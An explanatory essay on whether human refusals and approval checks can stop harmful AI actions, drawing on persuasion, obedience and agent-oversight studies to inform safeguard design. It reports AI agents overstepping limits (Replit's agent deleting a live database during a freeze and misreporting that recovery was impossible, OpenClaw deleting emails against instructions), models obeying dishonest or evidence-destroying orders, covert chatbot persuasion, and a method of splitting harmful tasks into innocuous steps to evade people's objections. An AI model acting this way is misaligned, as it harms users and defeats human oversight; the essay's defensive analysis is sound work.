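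These experiments measured changes in opinions, signatures and small sums of money. None measured whether an AI can persuade someone to do serious harm. Akbulut and colleagues explain that researchers cannot ethically cause real harm to find out. People may resist much more strongly when the harm is obvious. Experiments on dishonest advice, described in the next section, come closer to testing that.

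### Second opinions and competing sources

The administrator can ask a colleague before she deletes anything. Most of the evidence on persuasion comes from people who had no such chance. Liu and colleagues banned participants from searching the web, and Akbulut and colleagues kept people in the policy task from leaving the browser window and possibly discovering that the charities were fictitious. The results may therefore overstate how easily an AI could persuade someone who checks.

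A reader who doesn't notice that an AI is steering her has no particular reason to seek a second opinion. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants chose an e-book from a catalogue where a random fifth of the titles were sponsored. With an ordinary search page, 22.4% chose a sponsored book. With a chatbot instructed to promote those books, 61.2% did, and only 22.3% of the chatbot group reported noticing any bias. The stakes were tiny, since only about a third of participants preferred their book to a dollar, but most people who had kept their book still wanted it after the researchers revealed the promotion. A company rule that the reader must consult someone before deleting backups would work whether or not she suspected anything.

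Competing sources can also help, and even firm beliefs respond to evidence. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) had an AI argue against conspiracy theories that American participants believed. Its arguments reduced belief in most versions of the experiment, and the effect shrank substantially only when the AI was told not to use facts or reasoning. An informed colleague might likewise use evidence to talk the administrator out of a bad deletion, particularly if she already trusts him, but he would have to answer 37 claims, which takes a person a long time. A second AI could answer them faster, but none of these experiments tested two opposing persuaders on the same reader.

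### Shorter answers and warnings

Restricting the AI's answers leaves it less room to argue, but the restriction has to be severe to make it less persuasive. Costello and colleagues detected no loss of persuasion when they roughly halved the length of the AI's replies, or when they replaced the conversation with a single message tailored to the participant. Only 137 people received the shorter replies, and the researchers had planned a sample just large enough to detect a halving of the effect, so they could easily have missed a smaller loss.

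Other experiments found that limiting what the AI could write made it less persuasive. The AI that had to write at human speed and length lost about 30% of its effect. In the 2025 experiments, a single 200-word message was about two-thirds as persuasive as a conversation, so a paragraph is enough for most of the effect. A low-bandwidth oracle, which can only choose an answer from a fixed list, has no room to make an argument.

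Warnings had little effect in either experiment that tested them. Telling people that the AI would try to change their minds made no detectable difference to Costello and colleagues' results. Salvi and colleagues warned shoppers about the promotion and labelled the sponsored books, and 55.5% still chose a sponsored book. The difference from the unlabelled version could easily be due to chance.

### A system that acts needs no argument

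An AI that can delete the backups itself doesn't need to persuade anyone, which is the best answer to the claim that persuasion makes the reader worthless as a safeguard. Persuasion can at most raise *a* and *x* to 1, their values when the AI acts directly. People rejected more than half of the bad advice Claude gave them on the quiz.

The comparison assumes that both arrangements give the AI the same access, which may not be true. An AI with terminal access might have permission to delete files in only one folder. An administrator has her own passwords and the keys to the room that holds the offsite tapes. If an AI persuades her to use them, it can do damage that the AI with terminal access could not, so L may be larger. She could also give the AI her password, and from then on it would act directly. An organisation can limit this by restricting what any one reader can do, as well as what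 the AI can do.

### One person alone with the AI

Someone who talks to a chatbot for hours each night, and to few other people, has almost none of these protections. They rarely hear a second opinion, and nothing limits how much the AI can write. The conversations in these experiments lasted minutes, and the participants had volunteered for paid surveys. *Talk2AI* (2026) comes closer, with 770 Italian adults who each took part in four waves of persuasive conversations, but that is still far less contact than months of nightly use.

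Repeated contact with an AI could make it less persuasive. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, Claude's influence faded as the questions went on, while human influence did not. The researchers suggest that participants had learned that the AI was unreliable. An isolated user may never learn this if nothing tests what the AI tells her.

She may also need little persuading. An over-agreeable AI, like the GPT-4o update described earlier, can encourage what she is already inclined to do, and in the petition experiments the effects on action were largest among people who already agreed. An employer can require the administrator to speak to a colleague before she deletes the backups, but nobody can require that of someone using a chatbot alone at home.

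## Will people refuse to carry out harmful instructions?

A person who understands an instruction and hasn't been persuaded to follow it can refuse because it is wrong. Suppose the AI tells the administrator to delete the backups so that auditors won't find evidence of fraud. If she refuses, she lowers the acceptance rate *a* in the earlier formula. If she agrees but the colleague who holds the password refuses, he lowers the execution rate *x*. A program that runs the AI's commands would delete the backups unless someone had built in a check against such instructions.

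Her conscience doesn't protect against the stray space in her first command, because she doesn't think she is doing anything wrong. Conscience helps only when the person carrying out an instruction can see the harm, whether the instruction comes from a malicious person using an AI or from an AI with a harmful goal of its own.

### Cheating on someone else's behalf

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and language models responded to dishonest instructions. People wrote all the instructions, so the experiments don't show how people respond to an AI's orders.

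In the first comparison, 390 people saw ten die rolls and wrote instructions for someone else on how to report them. The writers earned one cent for each point reported. The true rolls totaled 35, so an honest report paid 35 cents and reporting ten sixes paid 60. Another 975 people then carried out four instructions each. For one of the four, chosen at random, they earned five cents for every roll they reported as the writer wanted.

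Refusing therefore cost the executors money. Two of the ten rolls were sixes, so an executor who reported honestly when the writer wanted ten sixes matched only two rolls and earned 10 cents instead of 50. Since each instruction had a one-in-four chance of counting, a refusal cost 10 cents on average.

The second comparison used a tax task. The writers earned money by sorting numbers and then had to declare their earnings, and 35% of the declared amount went to the Red Cross. The 869 people who filled in the declarations could earn up to $1 by matching what the writer wanted.

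*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a summary by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which led the research, reports that people fully carried out 42% of the fully dishonest instructions in the die-roll task and 26% in the tax task. GPT-4 carried out 93% and 61%, respectively. Across both tasks and all four models tested, Köbis and colleagues put the rates at roughly 25% to 40% for people and 60% to 95% for machines. Those carrying out the instructions didn't know whether each was written for a person or a machine, and it made little difference which kind they received.

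People's refusals look less impressive when partial cheating counts too. The tax task shows this most clearly.

| Executor told to declare no income | Declared everything | Declared part | Declared nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 35% | 39% | 26% |
| GPT-4 | 35% | 4% | 61% |

People and GPT-4 were equally likely to file an honest declaration. When they were dishonest, many people hid only some of the income, while GPT-4 hid all of it. If these partial cheats hid half the income on average, people hid 26% + 0.5 × 39% ≈ 46% of the total and GPT-4 hid 63%. On that assumption, people did almost three-quarters as much damage as GPT-4, although they fully obeyed less than half as often.

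These experiments involved small sums and anonymous strangers. An employee who defies her manager may lose her salary, which makes refusal harder, but she may also be more reluctant to destroy evidence of fraud than to misreport a die roll.

### Models that refuse and models that don't

Köbis and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, which date from 2023 and 2024. They also tried adding reminders to the instructions. GPT-4 usually stopped cheating at die rolls after any of these reminders, but the three newer models mostly kept cheating unless the user's own instruction ended with an explicit ban on misreporting, which a user who wants the model to cheat has no reason to add.

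Some newer models refuse much more firmly, at least when the crime is serious. In *I must delete the evidence*, Rivasseau (2026) had 16 models monitor messages at a fictional company, with instructions to obey the chief executive and protect the company's profits. The messages showed that an employee had found evidence of fraud, gone to meet the chief executive in the basement and then written that he was trapped there and bleeding. The chief executive told the model to delete the employee's messages.

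Rivasseau ran the scenario ten times with each model in January 2026. The models deleted messages in 105 of the 160 runs, or 66%. Mistral Large, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 deleted them every time, after reasoning explicitly about the crime. GPT-5.2, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did, and GPT-5.2 tried to get help for the employee in all ten runs. Newer models were not reliably better, since Gemini 3 Pro Preview deleted the messages in nine of its ten runs. Nobody gave the scenario to human employees, so there is no human rate for comparison.

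In Köbis and colleagues' tests without reminders, Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98% of the fully dishonest die-roll instructions. But it refused every time it was asked to cover up violence. A model's refusal rate, like a person's, depends on the request. Being tested may also affect a model's rate, because models sometimes recognise that they are in an experiment.

Ordinary business pressure can weaken a model's refusals even when it takes the rule into account. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) describes tests in which AI agents bought goods for a company whose policy required certified suppliers. Some internal company signals led agents to weigh the rule against the savings instead of simply following it. The agents openly justified their violations, so a person reading their reasoning could have caught the violations.

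### When the instruction comes from an AI

Several experiments have had an AI advise or instruct people. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023), participants read advice before reporting die rolls for money. Advice that encouraged dishonesty made people more dishonest, to a similar degree whether an AI or a person had written it.

*The corruptive force of AI-generated advice* (2021) reports a similar experiment with GPT-2, a very weak model by current standards. Advice encouraging dishonesty raised the average reported roll from 4.22 to 4.99. A fair die averages 3.5, so many people were probably cheating already, and advice to be honest left the average at 4.22. Telling participants that the advice came from an AI did not detectably change its effect.

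People who followed the dishonest advice in these two experiments kept the extra money, whereas the executors in Köbis and colleagues' experiments mostly earned money for somebody else. An AI would therefore have a better chance of finding a willing executor if the harm it suggested benefited the person it asked.

People seem more resistant when an AI orders them to harm someone else. In one experiment, 491 participants played a personnel officer deciding on a pay cut for an employee. A supervisor told them to cut the pay by $4,151 because the employee was a single parent and would probably miss more work. Participants moved their figure 31% of the way towards the demand when the supervisor was human and 24% when it was an AI. In a later version, 320 people thought they were setting a real partner's bonus, and they moved 40% of the way for a human and 29% for an AI. The AI's orders still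 influenced participants, but about a quarter less than a person's did.

People are less willing to follow harmful instructions from an AI than from a human, but this is a weak moral safeguard because they are also less willing to follow good ones. In *Employees Adhere Less to Moral Behavior Advice from AI Supervisors*, Xu, Zhao and Yu (2024) found that people followed ethical advice less when it came from an AI supervisor than from a human one. They attribute this to people worrying less about how an AI will judge them. An AI could also get around this reluctance by having a human manager pass on its instructions.

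### Orders from a person in the room

Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments suggest that people refuse much less often when an authority is standing next to them. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) describes a study he published in 1963, for which he recruited 40 men aged 20 to 50 to take part in what they were told was research on learning at Yale University. Each man thought he was giving another volunteer electric shocks for wrong answers, but the other volunteer was an actor and the shocks were fake. When a man hesitated, the experimenter told him to continue. All 40 went to at least 300 volts, and 26 (65%) went to the maximum of 450.

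Ethical rules now prevent researchers from repeating the experiment in full, so later versions stopped much earlier. Jerry Burger (2009) stopped at 150 volts, the point at which the learner first demands to be released. In his basic version, 28 of 40 people (70%) were ready to continue past that point, compared with 82.5% in a similar experiment by Milgram. About 79% of those who passed it in Milgram's work continued to 450 volts. If the same had been true of Burger's participants, about 55% of them would have reached 450 volts. In Poland, Dariusz Doliński and co-authors (2017) found that 72 of 80 people pressed all ten buttons on a machine whose last button was marked 150 volts.

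Milgram's own variations on his experiment, collected in his 1974 book, show how much the setting matters. When the experimenter gave his orders by telephone, only about one person in five obeyed to the end. An AI in a chat window is more like the experimenter on the telephone than the experimenter in the room, which is encouraging. But if the administrator's manager stands behind her and tells her to do whatever the AI recommends, she is again under orders from someone in the room.

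Some of Milgram's participants later said they had doubted the shocks were real, so 65% may overstate how many people would knowingly hurt someone. Even so, a company can't assume that most of its staff would defy a superior, and replacing them with AI might not change the result much. In CTech's *The AI agents knew it was immoral, and yet they did it*, the researcher Ziv Ben-Zion describes giving Milgram's scenario to several AI agents. They continued to 450 volts in 79% of 80 runs. When an agent refused because it was an AI, the researchers told it to imagine being human, which may have removed some genuine refusals.

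*Open source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks*, a post about another version of the test, suggests that models may keep going because they tend to continue a pattern they have begun. Milgram's shocks rose in 15-volt steps, so people also had to explain to themselves why the next shock was worse than the one they had just given. An AI that wanted the administrator to destroy evidence might likewise start by asking them to delete a file that hardly matters.

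### Stanislav Petrov

On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet command centre that received warnings from satellites. Its computers indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the warnings. He later said he had doubted them because a real attack was unlikely to begin with only five missiles, the system was new, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches.

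Petrov, whom people often cite as proof that a human conscience can stop a machine's mistake, was mainly deciding whether a report was true. This makes his case closer to catching an error than to refusing an immoral order. He also couldn't launch missiles himself. If he had reported an attack, his superiors would still have had to decide how to respond, and they might have doubted the report too.

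Petrov's single case shows that an officer can reject a machine's output under extreme pressure, but not how many officers would have done the same. Petrov is also famous because he was right. If the attack had been real, the same decision would have deprived his commanders of minutes of warning.

### How many people have to agree?

A plan that needs several people to comply is more likely to fail than a plan that needs one. If *k* people must all comply, and each refuses independently with probability *r*, the plan succeeds with probability (1 − r)^k. The second and third rows of the table use refusal rates from Milgram's first experiment and the die-roll task, counting anything short of full compliance as a refusal.

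| Chance that each person refuses | 1 person needed | 3 people | 10 people | 50 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 86% | 60% | 8% |
| 35% (Milgram) | 65% | 27% | 1.3% | Below 0.001% |
| 58% (die rolls) | 42% | 7% | 0.02% | Below 0.001% |

A plan that needs many people can fail even if each of them rarely refuses. If each person has a 5% chance of refusing, a plan that needs 50 people fails more than nine times in ten. But this assumes that their decisions are independent and that nobody can replace a person who refuses.

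People's decisions to refuse are not independent if the same circumstances affect everyone. Suppose a plan needs five people. In half of all cases a respected director backs it and each person refuses with probability 10%, while in the other half nobody backs it and each refuses with probability 90%. The average refusal rate is 50%, so treating the decisions as independent gives the plan a 0.5⁵ ≈ 3% chance of success. The true chance is 0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵ ≈ 30%. This is a common-cause failure, because the director's support makes all five people less likely to refuse.

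Seeing others refuse can also make people more willing to refuse. In another of Milgram's variations, two actors posing as fellow volunteers refused to go on, and only 4 of 40 people then continued to the end. An AI that talks to each executor separately can keep them from learning that others have refused.

If the person organising the plan can replace anyone who refuses, refusal only adds search time. If r is the refusal rate, finding one willing person takes 1/(1 − r) attempts on average. At the die-roll rate, that is 1/0.42 ≈ 2.4 attempts, so filling ten roles takes about 24. If each attempt takes a day, refusals delay the plan by about two weeks.

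The delay becomes dangerous to the organiser if people who refuse also raise the alarm. Suppose each of them reports the plan with probability *q*, and one report is enough to stop it. The chance of filling a role before anyone reports is

(1 − r) / (1 − r + rq).

With r = 0.58 and q = 0.1, the chance of filling one role is 0.42/0.478 ≈ 88%, and the chance of filling all ten is about 27%. If half of those who refuse report the plan, the chance of filling all ten falls to about 0.5%. An organisation that wants its staff to act as a safeguard should therefore give them someone to report to and protect those who report. A refusal is also more effective where no substitute can take the step, which depends on how the organisation arranges its refusal points.

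### Getting around people's scruples

All of these calculations assume that the people carrying out a plan know its purpose. Suppose ten people take part in the plan to destroy the evidence, but only two know what it is for. At the die-roll rate, the chance of success is 0.42² ≈ 18%, about a thousand times as high as if all ten knew.

An AI can keep people from recognizing a harmful task by dividing it into harmless-looking steps. To destroy evidence, it could ask one employee to move some old accounts into a temporary folder, another to set the folder to empty itself every Friday, and a third to exclude temporary folders from the backups. Splitting the task requires more people, but each of them has less reason to object. If one person asked to destroy the evidence has a 58% chance of refusing, the plan has a 42% chance of being carried out. If five people each handle one step and each has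 an independent 2% chance of refusing, that rises to about 90%.

AI agents can also carry out harmful instructions that don't look suspicious. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes people asking AI agents to run commands and hand over files and private emails without permission from the agents' owners. The agents complied with most of the requests, and one agent disclosed 124 email records. They refused only the requests that looked obviously suspicious.

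An organiser can also look for executors who have no objection. If 90% of people would refuse a task, a group of 20 still has an 88% chance of including someone who would agree (1 − 0.9²⁰). Köbis and colleagues let people choose an executor after seeing how each candidate had reported past die rolls. Participants preferred the dishonest candidates, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. Average refusal rates are therefore a poor guide to how someone will behave when a dishonest employer has selected them for obedience.

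Finally, people object less when they feel that somebody else is responsible. In one version of Milgram's experiment, the participant did a supporting task while another person gave the shocks, and 37 of 40 people continued to the end. FORRT's open textbook *Obedience to Authority* reports Milgram's explanation that people can enter an "agentic state" in which they see themselves as instruments of an authority's wishes. The administrator might tell herself that the AI proposed the deletion and her manager approved it, while the manager assumes that she would have objected if anything were wrong.

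People can also feel less responsible for dishonesty when they delegate a task to an AI. Köbis and colleagues found that 95% of people reported their own die rolls honestly. When people had to write exact rules for a machine, about 75% asked for honest reports. When they only had to set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15% chose full accuracy. The economist Agne Kajackaite, who was not involved in the research, suggested in Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* that cheating may hurt people's self-image less when they only nudge someone else towards it.

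A manager could ask an AI for the cheapest way to pass an audit without ever asking it to hide anything. If the AI writes instructions that happen to destroy evidence, and an administrator follows them because she assumes management has a good reason, no one in the company has decided to commit fraud. If she refused, someone might have to state the purpose openly. She can achieve much the same by asking what the deletion is for before she does it.

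### Soldiers, officials and seizures of power

Refusal matters most when the person giving the orders wants to take over a country. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove a historical check on such people. Even a dictator needs soldiers to use force and officials to run the state, and they may refuse. In Moscow in August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed soon afterwards. If AI systems could do the work, a leader would no longer need soldiers and officials to cooperate.

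Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways this could happen. A head of state or company could openly build AI systems loyal to him personally. Someone at an AI developer could give its models a secret loyalty that would remain after the army or government started using them. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to plan, hack or design weapons faster than anyone could respond.

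Replacing people with AI can make a coup more likely to succeed, even if each person would probably have obeyed. If a coup needs 50 irreplaceable people, and each has an independent 5% chance of refusing, it has about an 8% chance of success. If 50 copies of one AI model do the same jobs and all respond alike, with a 5% chance of refusing, the coup has a 95% chance of success. Real armies can replace many of their soldiers, and soldiers often obey terrible orders, so the human check is weaker than in this example. But even a modest check can deter someone who expects prison or death if the coup fails.

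The main reply is that developers can train AI to refuse. Davidson and his co-authors agree, and recommend that developers train their systems to follow the law and not to help with coups. They also recommend independent checks for secret loyalties. A well-trained model might be a better safeguard than a soldier, because nobody can threaten its family and testers can give it thousands of illegal orders before an army uses it. The four models that never deleted the messages in Rivasseau's tests show that training can produce consistent refusals in at least one scenario.

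However, a leader can ask an AI again without the risk he runs with a soldier, who would remember the first request and might tell his comrades. Suppose a model refuses an illegal order 98% of the time, and the leader can reword it 100 times in fresh conversations. If the attempts are independent and nobody else sees them, the chance that the model agrees at least once is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%. An AI offers protection similar to a soldier's only if somebody outside the leader's control sees the refused orders.

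Whoever controls an AI model's training also controls what the model will refuse. A leader who wants obedient soldiers has to recruit, frighten or dismiss people, and thousands may notice. If he controls the AI developer, a few engineers might be able to change every copy of the model in one update. Training an AI to refuse is therefore a good safeguard only if he can't order it to be retrained. That still depends on people, because the engineers would have to refuse his order.

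## Where should a person be able to say no before an irreversible step?

A refusal prevents harm only if it comes before the damage. The administrator can't examine everything the AI does, so the company has to choose which steps need her approval first. That choice depends largely on how hard each step would be to undo.

### What undoing costs

Many actions are partly reversible because someone can make up for some of their effects. *Task-State Governance* (2026) gives the example of sending a cancellation message after a mistaken notification. As with the deleted backups, how reversible a step is depends on what the remedy costs and how much time is left to apply it.

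| Step | How someone could undo it | Time available | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a file under version control, which keeps earlier versions | Restore the earlier version | Often years | Very little |
| Sending an email | Cancel it during a sending delay, or send a correction | Seconds to cancel | The recipient has read it |
| Wiring money to the wrong account | Ask the receiving bank to return it | Until the recipient moves the money | The whole loss |
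| Releasing an organism that breeds in the wild | Find and remove every one | Until it spreads | A permanent population |

Australia released cane toads in Queensland in 1935 to protect sugar cane from beetles, and has never managed to get rid of them.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) lists three conditions for restoring something exactly. Someone must have a full record of the earlier state. The person or program undoing the step must be able to write that state back without anyone else's help. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An activity log may meet only the first condition.

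Undoing a step also gets harder as people build on it. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring a saved copy of a file erased changes that a colleague had made since the AI's edit. Software that merged the two versions worked when the changes were in separate paragraphs, but it left overlapping changes for a person to resolve. Waghmare and Sufi found a similar problem with databases. If the AI wrongly adds a table and a colleague then records an order in it, deleting the table returns the database exactly to its earlier state but loses the order.

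*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of AI agents with lasting memory, found a way to roll back mistakes in only 27 of 435 works. Ways to undo effects outside the system, such as payments, were even rarer.

### When reading is the irreversible step

Text that people read can do more permanent damage than a direct action, because it can disclose private information as soon as somebody reads it, before anyone acts on it. Suppose the administrator asks why a colleague's account is locked, and the AI replies that he is away for cancer treatment. Once she has read the reply, it is too late for her to refuse to learn this. If the AI had instead made a bad edit to a file under version control, she could have restored the file in a minute.

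Waghmare and Sufi put deliberate disclosure to outsiders in the highest of their five risk classes, even if the sender can delete the message. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) similarly points out that cancelling an agent's action does not remove data that someone has already copied.

People can sometimes make disclosed information worthless, for example by changing a leaked password, but they can't do this with a diagnosis or with working instructions for a weapon. To protect information like that, a person has to be able to say no before the text reaches its reader. The company could stop the AI from opening medical records at all, or have someone who already has access to them check the answer first.

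### When is a check worth its cost?

A check is worth making if it saves more on average than it costs:

p × d × L > c

- p is the chance that the step is harmful.
- d is the chance that the person catches the harm and stops the step.
- L is the loss that stopping it prevents.
- c is the cost of the check.

In the first section, L was the damage if nobody repaired any of it. Here, L is the damage that would remain after repairs, plus the cost of the repairs, so it is small for a step that is easy to undo.

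Suppose a hosting company's AI agent has two jobs: editing files under version control, and deleting the production databases (the live databases that businesses run on) of customers who have left. If we assume staff time costs £30 an hour and invent the other figures, the rule produces opposite results for the two jobs.

| | Routine file edit | Deleting a production database |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the step is harmful (p) | 2% | 0.5% |
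| Chance of catching it (d) | 60% | 60% |
| Loss prevented (L) | £5, for ten minutes of repair | £200,000 |
| Average saving (p × d × L) | 6p | £600 |
| Cost of the check (c) | 50p, for one minute | £10, for 20 minutes |
| Worth checking? | No | Yes |

In this example, harmful edits are four times as common as harmful deletions, but the check should go on deletions because the loss from a harmful deletion is 40,000 times as large. If only one deletion in 12,000 were harmful, the check would break even.

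If a good backup let the company restore a deleted database for £2,000, the check would save £6 on average and no longer justify 20 minutes of work. Staff might do better to use that time to make sure the backup can be restored.

The rule has weaknesses. The company has to guess p, and may have no past cases to guess from. The cost c should include any delay and any legitimate steps that the reviewer wrongly refuses, which were common in the approval study by Hossain and colleagues. The rule also uses averages, so it treats a 1% chance of losing £1 million like a certain loss of £10,000. If losing £1 million would bankrupt the company, it should check even when the rule wouldn't require it.

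### The hidden cost of another prompt

Each new check also takes attention from the others. Suppose an employee reviews one database deletion a day, which saves an average of £600. The company then adds 100 smaller prompts a day, each of which saves an average of £1 and takes 50p of her time. These prompts would otherwise gain the company £50 a day. But if they tire her so much that her chance of catching a mistaken deletion falls from 60% to 30%, the deletion review saves only £300. The company is then £250 a day worse off, even though each new prompt, considered alone, saves more than it costs.

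The corrected rule is p × d × L > c + D, where D is the value that existing checks lose when the new one is added. In this example D is £3 per prompt, six times the visible cost. I made up the fall in d, and it may be different elsewhere.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) proposes an "approval gate" to limit approval fatigue and irreversible damage. The gate sorts actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do. It blocks some dangerous actions outright, lets low-risk ones run and sends the rest to a person. If irreversible steps make up only a small share of an agent's actions, as Anthropic has estimated, people could be asked for approval only rarely.

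Placing approval prompts well doesn't always require many more of them. Waghmare and Sufi applied two approval rules to recordings of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working as an agent. The first rule required approval before actions that change something. The second also required approval, once the agent had read any data, before any action that could send data out. In 29 recordings, an attack had succeeded and the researchers could identify the action responsible. The first rule would have required approval before 18 of those actions, and the second before all 29. Across 1,209 recordings with no attack, the second rule would have raised the number of prompts only from 1,895 to 1,904.

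All 11 extra catches came from treating web visits as possible leaks, since the address in a web page request can contain private data. No person answered any of these prompts, so the test shows only where a person would have been asked.

### Checks that save time

A check can also stop an agent from building on a mistake. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026; first released in October 2025) worked out when to interrupt a long task for confirmation. The researchers first watched eight people use existing agents, which usually let users check only the final result. When the result was wrong, people typically went back to the start, looked for the first bad step, told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid everything from there.

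The researchers used this pattern to build a model that calculates the expected time for each possible schedule of checks and picks the fastest. Frequent checks take time, but they leave fewer steps to search and redo after a mistake.

They then tested the schedules on 48 people supervising simulated agents that filled a shopping basket, edited images or played a cooking game. The tasks had 8 to 16 steps. Tasks took an average of 265 seconds with a check only at the end and 229 seconds, or 13.54% less, with the model's intermediate checks. Of the participants, 81% preferred the intermediate checks.

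Intermediate checks saved more time the earlier the agent went wrong. They cut the time by about 29% for early mistakes and about 2% for mistakes in the middle, but added 4.5% for late ones, because by then there was little left to redo.

This is good evidence for checking early in a long task, but the model includes only time. Suppose the tenth of 12 steps permanently deletes a folder. If the agent is usually accurate, the fastest schedule could have a single check at the end, two steps after the deletion. Zhou and colleagues recognise the problem and call for research on mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems. A company could use their schedule for ordinary steps and always pause the agent immediately before an irreversible one so that a person can refuse it.

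Users might not put checks in the right places. Participants wanted fewer checks on tasks they considered trivial, such as adding groceries to a basket, even though agents often got that task wrong.

### Rules written in advance

People could decide beforehand what an agent may do, instead of approving each step. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this in August 2026 with 113 Americans who did not work in software. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks the participant had assigned, and seven went beyond those tasks ("overreach").

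One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, an AI model reviewed the actions in advance and let eight run without asking the group. The third group wrote four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| | Step-by-step approval | Automated review | Rules written in advance |
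|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Permanent deletion of an old timesheet approved when prompted | 35% | 36% | 59% |

After statistical adjustment, the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than step-by-step approval, with a 95% interval from 8.1 to 32.1 points. The 14.5-point gap between the rules and automated review was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

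The rules failed mostly because they left the decisions for later. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran in this group, participants had approved 133 when the assistant asked, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Even for private information, where "never" would have blocked all the overreach without blocking any necessary actions, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask".

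Some of these approvals were probably sensible. For example, 88% of people in the step-by-step group approved telephoning the airport to confirm a flight, which counted as overreach. But people also approved actions they had earlier said they didn't want. In the rules group, 56 prompts were for actions that people had earlier said "never" to when shown an example, and they approved 24 of them.

The study doesn't show why the rules group approved so much more. Its members saw prompts only for categories they had set to "ask", so the groups' approval rates aren't directly comparable. Yan also added people to this group after the original random assignment, but the gap was slightly larger, at 25 points, among those assigned at random. No participant had real money or files at risk.

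The group with 18 prompts also refused more overreach than either group with about ten, so the results don't support the idea that fewer prompts make people more careful. But those 18 decisions took less than two and a half minutes in total, so the study provides little evidence about how people behave when they answer prompts all day for months.

It is probably safer never to let an AI delete anything permanently, and to have a member of staff do the rare necessary deletions by hand. Requiring the AI to ask first only postpones the decision to a moment when the person may be in a hurry.

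### Telling an agent to ask first

Yan's simulated assistant always waited when the rule was "ask", but in two well-known cases, real agents went ahead after being told to wait.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's AI agent. He had declared a freeze on changes, but Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted the live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. According to SaaStr, the agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters, but Replit offered no way to enforce a freeze.

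The agent then wrote that recovery was impossible, but Lemkin recovered the data. A deletion that staff could undo may become permanent if they believe such a message and either give up or overwrite the copy they need.

In the second case, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her main email inbox in February 2026. TechBriefly (2026) reported that she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to." It deleted more than 200 emails. According to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*, she told it to stop from her phone, but this had no effect, and she had to run to the computer.

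The same instruction had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Yue believes that the larger inbox triggered *compaction*, in which an agent shortens the earlier part of its conversation to make room for more. *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent* (Çıtak, 2026) reports that her instruction to wait was lost in the process. Yue called it a "rookie mistake" (Ahmed, 2026, *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*).

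Lemkin and Yue both thought they would have a chance to say no. But an instruction to ask first is only more text for the model to weigh, and the deletion goes ahead if the model ignores it, misreads it or no longer has it. An enforced stop works outside the model. For example, the administrator's company could give the agent an account that can read the backups but can't delete them. A separate program would hold the permission to delete and use it only after the administrator approves. The company can check whether a stop is enforced by asking if the step would still go ahead were the AI to disregard every instruction.

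Lemkin's and Yue's arrangements were direct actuation from the start under the first section's test, because the deletions ran without anyone's consent. A command to stop has the same weakness if it works only if the model obeys it. Yue needed a switch that cut off the agent's access, and the nearest one was on her computer.

After the deletion, Replit separated development data from live data. Replit's *Development and production databases* describes one database where users and the agent can experiment and another for the published app's live data. SaaStr reports that the agent can reach only the development database by default. Replit also announced a mode in which the agent can only chat and plan, but SaaStr doubted that this would enforce a freeze.

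Enforced stops can have gaps too. An agent that can't delete a file may still overwrite it with an empty one. Yan separately tested software that used an AI model to classify agents' tools by their descriptions. In simulations of "never" rules for each type of action, the software failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked. A fixed limit on what the agent's account can do is more dependable because it doesn't rely on a model to interpret descriptions.

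### What a working refusal point needs

Even a perfectly enforced stop only delivers the question to a person. Whether she can give a useful answer depends on five things.

She needs the authority to make her refusal final. If a manager can approve the deletion after she refuses, the manager makes the final decision, and the company should make sure he has the information she had. The software must also enforce her refusal. Lemkin was entitled to freeze his own app, but the freeze did not stop the agent.

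She needs enough time to look into the request. Yan's step-by-step group spent about eight seconds on each action, roughly a quarter of the time people took with the ledger in Hossain and colleagues' study. The tasks were different, but eight seconds is hardly enough to find out where a file came from. If a request reaches her five minutes before a deadline, she may have to either approve it unread or cause a delay that others will blame on her.

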